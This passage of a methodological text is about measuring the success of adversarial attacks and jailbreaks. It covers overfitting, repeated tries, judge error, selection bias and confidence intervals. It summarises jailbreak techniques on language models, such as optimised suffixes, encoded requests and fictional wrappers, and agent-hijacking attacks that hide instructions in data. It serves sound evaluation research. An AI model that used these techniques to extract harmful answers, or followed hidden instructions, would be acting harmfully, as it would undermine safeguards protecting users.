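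An attack can also overfit to the random transformations a defence applies. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined a defence that randomly resizes each image and pads it with a border before classifying it. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The defence's designers had optimised their strongest attack over a small, fixed set of these, and the classifier still labelled 32.8% of images correctly. Athalye and colleagues concluded that this attack had overfitted to the fixed set. When they optimised over the whole range instead, accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they counted a success only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

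Overfitting is only one reason why an attack may fail on new inputs. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences. The designers of almost all of these defences had tried adaptive attacks, which are built for a particular defence. Many of those attacks used a loss function that was a poor guide to success, so they would have done badly on any data. Measuring success on the attack training set helps to distinguish this kind of failure from overfitting.

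A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness if the search often fails against vulnerable models too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for this. If a procedure succeeds with probability $q_1$ against a vulnerable model and $q_0$ against a safe one, $n$ independent failures multiply the odds that the model is vulnerable by

$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

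Suppose a search finds a suffix that works on new requests in 30% of runs against a vulnerable model, and never against a safe one. One failed run then multiplies the odds that the model is vulnerable by 0.7, and ten failed runs multiply them by 0.028. Testing the suffix from one failed run on thousands more requests adds almost no evidence, because it is still only one run. Results can vary this much between runs, as they did for the suffixes that Dotsinski and Eustratiadis made for Llama-3.1-8B.

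### When two defences change places

Overfitting can also change which of two defences looks better. The table shows fooling rates, so lower is better for the defender. Defence A is the classifier from the example above.

| Images used to make the perturbation | Images used to score it | Defence A | Defence B | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | The same 100 | 95% | 70% | B |
| 100 | 5,000 new images | 30% | 45% | A |
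| 10,000 | 5,000 new images | 75% | 55% | B |

With 100 images, the search finds B's main weakness but mostly fits A's responses to individual pictures. It takes 10,000 images to find the pattern that works on A in general. A larger test set would not correct the ranking in the second row, because the 15-point difference on 5,000 test images is already about 16 standard errors. The ranking is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not hold against an attacker with more data.

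The example is invented, but the amount of data does affect some networks much more than others, as results with gradient aggregation on AlexNet and ResNet-152 showed. Comparing defences from different papers is even riskier, since one paper may have used 500 images and the other 10,000.

In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021), the ranking of two defences reversed because the kind of attack changed, not the amount of data. The paper tested several defences against reusable patches on small photographs. When the search for a patch started from random noise, a model defended by universal adversarial training kept 41% accuracy and one defended by shared adversarial training kept 7%. With patches transferred from other models, they kept 12% and 33%. Against the worst of four kinds of attack, they kept only 9% and 6%, so neither defence was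 much use. Metzen and colleagues attribute the 41% to overfitting by the first model, which had become robust only to patches that started from noise.

### The best attack on each input

Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks on each image and counting the image as vulnerable if any of them succeeds. For attacks $a_1,\dots,a_m$, where $a_j(x)$ is the perturbation that attack $j$ makes for image $x$, the success rate is

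$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,s\big(x_i,a_j(x_i)\big).$$

Suppose one attack succeeds on 450 of 1,000 images and another on 400, with 250 images in common. The first attack's success rate is 45%, but at least one of the two succeeds on 600 images, or 60%. An attacker with access to the model can run both attacks on an image and use whichever works, so 60% is the better estimate of the model's vulnerability.

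Counting an image as fooled if any attack succeeds does not inflate the measured success rate, because worst-case robustness on an image requires that no permitted perturbation fools the model. Adding attacks can raise the measured rate towards the true worst case but never above it, provided that the model gives consistent answers and the researcher judges success correctly. Tramèr and colleagues used this approach on a defended model that sorts images into ten classes. For each image, they aimed an attack at each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. Together with a better loss function, this lowered the model's accuracy from 30% to 11%.

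Choosing one reusable perturbation by its test score is different, because the attacker has to use the same perturbation on every later input. The maximum is now over averages, and it is biased upwards:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j \hat S_n(\delta_j)\Big]\ \ge\ \max_j S(\delta_j).$$

If 20 suffixes each have a true success rate of 45% and their errors are independent, the highest measured success rate among them on 100 test requests averages about 54%, even though the expected success rate of each suffix on new requests is still 45%.

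An attacker could also carry a list of reusable attacks and try them all on each request. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) measured this for an attack that teaches a language model a code and then sends the request in that code. The researchers tried 36 settings on 100 requests. On Mistral-7B, the average setting succeeded on 16% of the requests and the best on 81%. An attacker who tried all 36 would have succeeded on every request. The 81% may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the best setting using the same requests they scored it on, but the runner-up scored 80%, so choosing between those two probably added no more than about 2 points.

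The combined success rate suits an attacker who can make 36 attempts and recognise a success, but it is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting reached 17% and the combined rate was 43%. A judge that wrongly passed 1.5% of answers, with independent errors, would produce a combined rate of 42% even if no attack had worked.

### A final attack as a test set

Designers often test a defence with an attack, adjust the defence, and test it again. This fits the defence to the attack, just as an attacker fits a perturbation to images. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend building one last adaptive attack after the defence is final, which they call "analogous to evaluating a model on the test data".

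One defence that Athalye and colleagues examined shows the need to test a defence with an attack built for it. The defence encoded colour values in a way that blocked ordinary gradients, and its designers trained the model against an attack of their own. The model kept 80% accuracy against that attack but only 30% against a new one that Athalye and colleagues designed for it.

A final attack differs from a test set in two ways. A test set is ideally a random sample, so its score is as likely to be a little too low as too high, whereas a final attack depends on the skill of the people who build it, and the model's accuracy against it is only an upper limit on robustness. It is also wrong to evaluate a perturbation on several test sets and report the best score, but right to run several final attacks and report the strongest when the claim concerns the worst case for each input. In both cases,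 a designer who changes the system after seeing the result needs a new test.

A test of robustness to reusable attacks needs both a new attack and new inputs. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from CAISI, a centre within NIST, describes such a test. It covers attacks that hide instructions in data read by an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent based on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers then developed new attacks on a random subset of the tasks and tried them on held-out tasks, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. If CAISI picked the strongest by its held-out score, the 81% includes some selection bias, but this is very unlikely to explain a 70-point difference. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

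Public attacks create another problem, because developers can train a model to recognise them. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) keep the attacks in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* secret, partly to prevent this. They sent 264 harmful requests to eight models, both in plain form and with eleven attacks applied. The attacks raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%, but the rate fell for three models. These three may refuse anything that looks like a known attack, in which case the result would be weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar attacks. Other possible explanations are that the models are robust, that they failed to understand the altered requests, or that the judge made errors.

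### What a success rate estimates

A success rate estimates a probability defined over some population of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore argue that comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each rate estimates its own accurately.

They describe an attack method as a process that takes a model $L_0$, a set of requests $D_0$ and a judge $J_0$, and returns one or more ways of changing a request:

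$$\mathcal{T}:(L_0,D_0,J_0)\mapsto\{\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K\}.$$

Each $\tau_k$ is a change such as adding a particular suffix. The researcher then computes the success rate with a model $L$, requests $D$ and a judge $J$. Any of these three may also have been used to build the attack.

| Component | If building and scoring use the same one | If they use different ones |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Success on the attacked model | Transfer |
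| Requests | Success on the attack training set | Success on new requests |
| Judge | Success that may exploit the judge's mistakes | Success by a separate standard |

In an appendix, Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish "in-sample" rates, computed on the requests used to build or tune the attack, from "transfer" rates, computed on unseen requests. They also note that the rate generally rises with the number of options from which the researcher picks the best. They do not analyse the difference between the two rates as overfitting, but one can infer from their definitions that the generalisation gap for one finished suffix is the in-sample rate minus the rate on new requests from the same source.

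An in-sample rate is therefore valid, but it measures something few readers want to know. It also depends on the number of training requests, because a search can fit 25 requests more closely than 500. If two papers report in-sample rates for the same attack, one using 25 requests and the other 500, the rates estimate different quantities.

The two sets of requests can also overlap partially. Suppose a researcher tests the suffix from the first example on 100 requests, including the 25 used to make it. If the suffix succeeds on 88% of those 25 and 55% of the other 75, the reported rate is about 63%. The excess over 55% is the share of overlapping requests times the gap between the two success rates, here a quarter of 33 points, or about 8 points.

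Using the same judge to guide the search and to score the final answers carries a similar risk, since the search may find answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, recommend a separate judge for the final score where possible, and disclose that the model behind one of their own judges also helped to build two of the attacks. However, when Chouldechova and colleagues reran a published attack that picks the best of many answers, using a separate scorer instead of the final judge to pick the answer lowered the success rate only modestly.

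### Inflation that new requests do not remove

An attack can have a high success rate because it gets many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat in which an attack that varies the model's sampling settings scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31. The first attack had 392 tries per request (eight answers under each of 49 settings), while GCG had one. Overfitting does not explain this difference, and 392 tries would give the same advantage on new requests. CAISI found a similar effect for five malicious tasks, where average success rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

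Repeating a plain request can work without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with a setting that makes its answers more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best attack in an earlier study reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the attack may have added little. A fair baseline allows as many tries for the plain request as for the attack.

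The number of tries can also change the ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared a method that rewrites the request with one that wraps it in a fictional story. On the model Vicuna-7B, the rewriting method succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 answers per request, and the story method succeeded on 32% with one. When both were allowed up to five answers, the rewriting method fell to 16% and the story method rose to 66%. The change also reduced the rewriting method's starting points from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

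Judge error is another source of inflation. If a judge accepts a share $\text{TPR}$ of real successes and wrongly accepts a share $\text{FPR}$ of failures, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected score with one try is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate. With a false-positive rate of 5%, a model that never complies scores 5%. With 50 tries per request and independent errors, it scores 92%.

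Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can affect measured success after many tries. They sent 50 plain requests, 100 times each, to Llama 2 7B. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes, while a language model with a stricter scoring guide counted 25. An informal check by hand found success on about 42% of the requests. The model had complied with none of the requests in a single try, so repetition did produce real successes, but the first judge counted more than twice as many as the hand check.

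Testing a suffix on new requests exposes overfitting, giving each attack the same number of tries makes attacks comparable, and comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels reveals the judge's mistakes. A paper may need all three checks, because a suffix can overfit its training requests and also benefit from repeated tries and a lenient judge.

### What a confidence interval covers

A success rate of 45% on 100 test requests has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 55%. With 495 requests, it narrows to about 41% to 49%. On a batch of 64 images, as in the genetic algorithm of Wang and colleagues, 29 successes give an interval of 34% to 57%. These figures come from the Wilson formula,

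$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of inputs and $z=1.96$. Halving the width takes about four times as many inputs.

The formula assumes the perturbation was fixed before the researcher drew the inputs, which is not true of the attack training set. In the first example, 22 successes on 25 training requests give an interval of 70% to 96%, but the true rate on new requests is 55%. The interval accounts for random variation in which requests were drawn, but not for the search fitting the suffix to those requests.

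Choosing the best of several scores also breaks the assumption. With the 20 equally good suffixes above, a best score of 54% has an interval of about 44% to 63%, which barely includes the true rate of 45%. The best score is often even higher, and the whole interval lies above the true rate about 44% of the time, compared with about 3% for a suffix chosen in advance.

Using more test requests does not solve this. With 495 requests instead of 100, the winner's score exceeds its true rate by about 4 points on average instead of 9, but the interval shrinks in proportion, so it misses the true rate about as often. The researcher can widen the interval to allow for 20 candidates, from about 10 points either side to 15 on 100 requests. Testing only the winner on new requests gives a narrower interval than this and also removes the bias from the score.

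A confidence interval for one suffix also gives little information about the method that produced it. Two of the suffixes from Dotsinski and Eustratiadis worked on 71 and 3 of 100 requests. Their intervals are about 61% to 79% and 1% to 8%, and neither interval predicts the result of the next search. If success rates vary between searches with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of five searches has a standard error of about 11 points, no matter how many requests the researcher tests. A suffix's interval also doesn't account for requests from another source or errors by the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues, whose main concern is systematic error, make the general point that confidence intervals deal with sampling variation.

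### What a paper has to report

For a reader to check the generalisation gap, a paper has to give:

- the success rate on the attack training set and on unseen inputs, with the same model, judge and number of tries;
- the size and source of the training, validation and test sets, and any overlap or near-duplicates between them;
- the number of perturbations, settings and saved versions that the researchers compared, and the data they used to choose among them;
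- the number of separate searches, with the result of each;
- the success rate without an attack, with the same number of tries;
- the judge used during the search, the judge used for the final score, and the error rate of the final judge on answers labelled by people;
- for a claim that a model is robust, success on unseen inputs for several sizes of attack training set.
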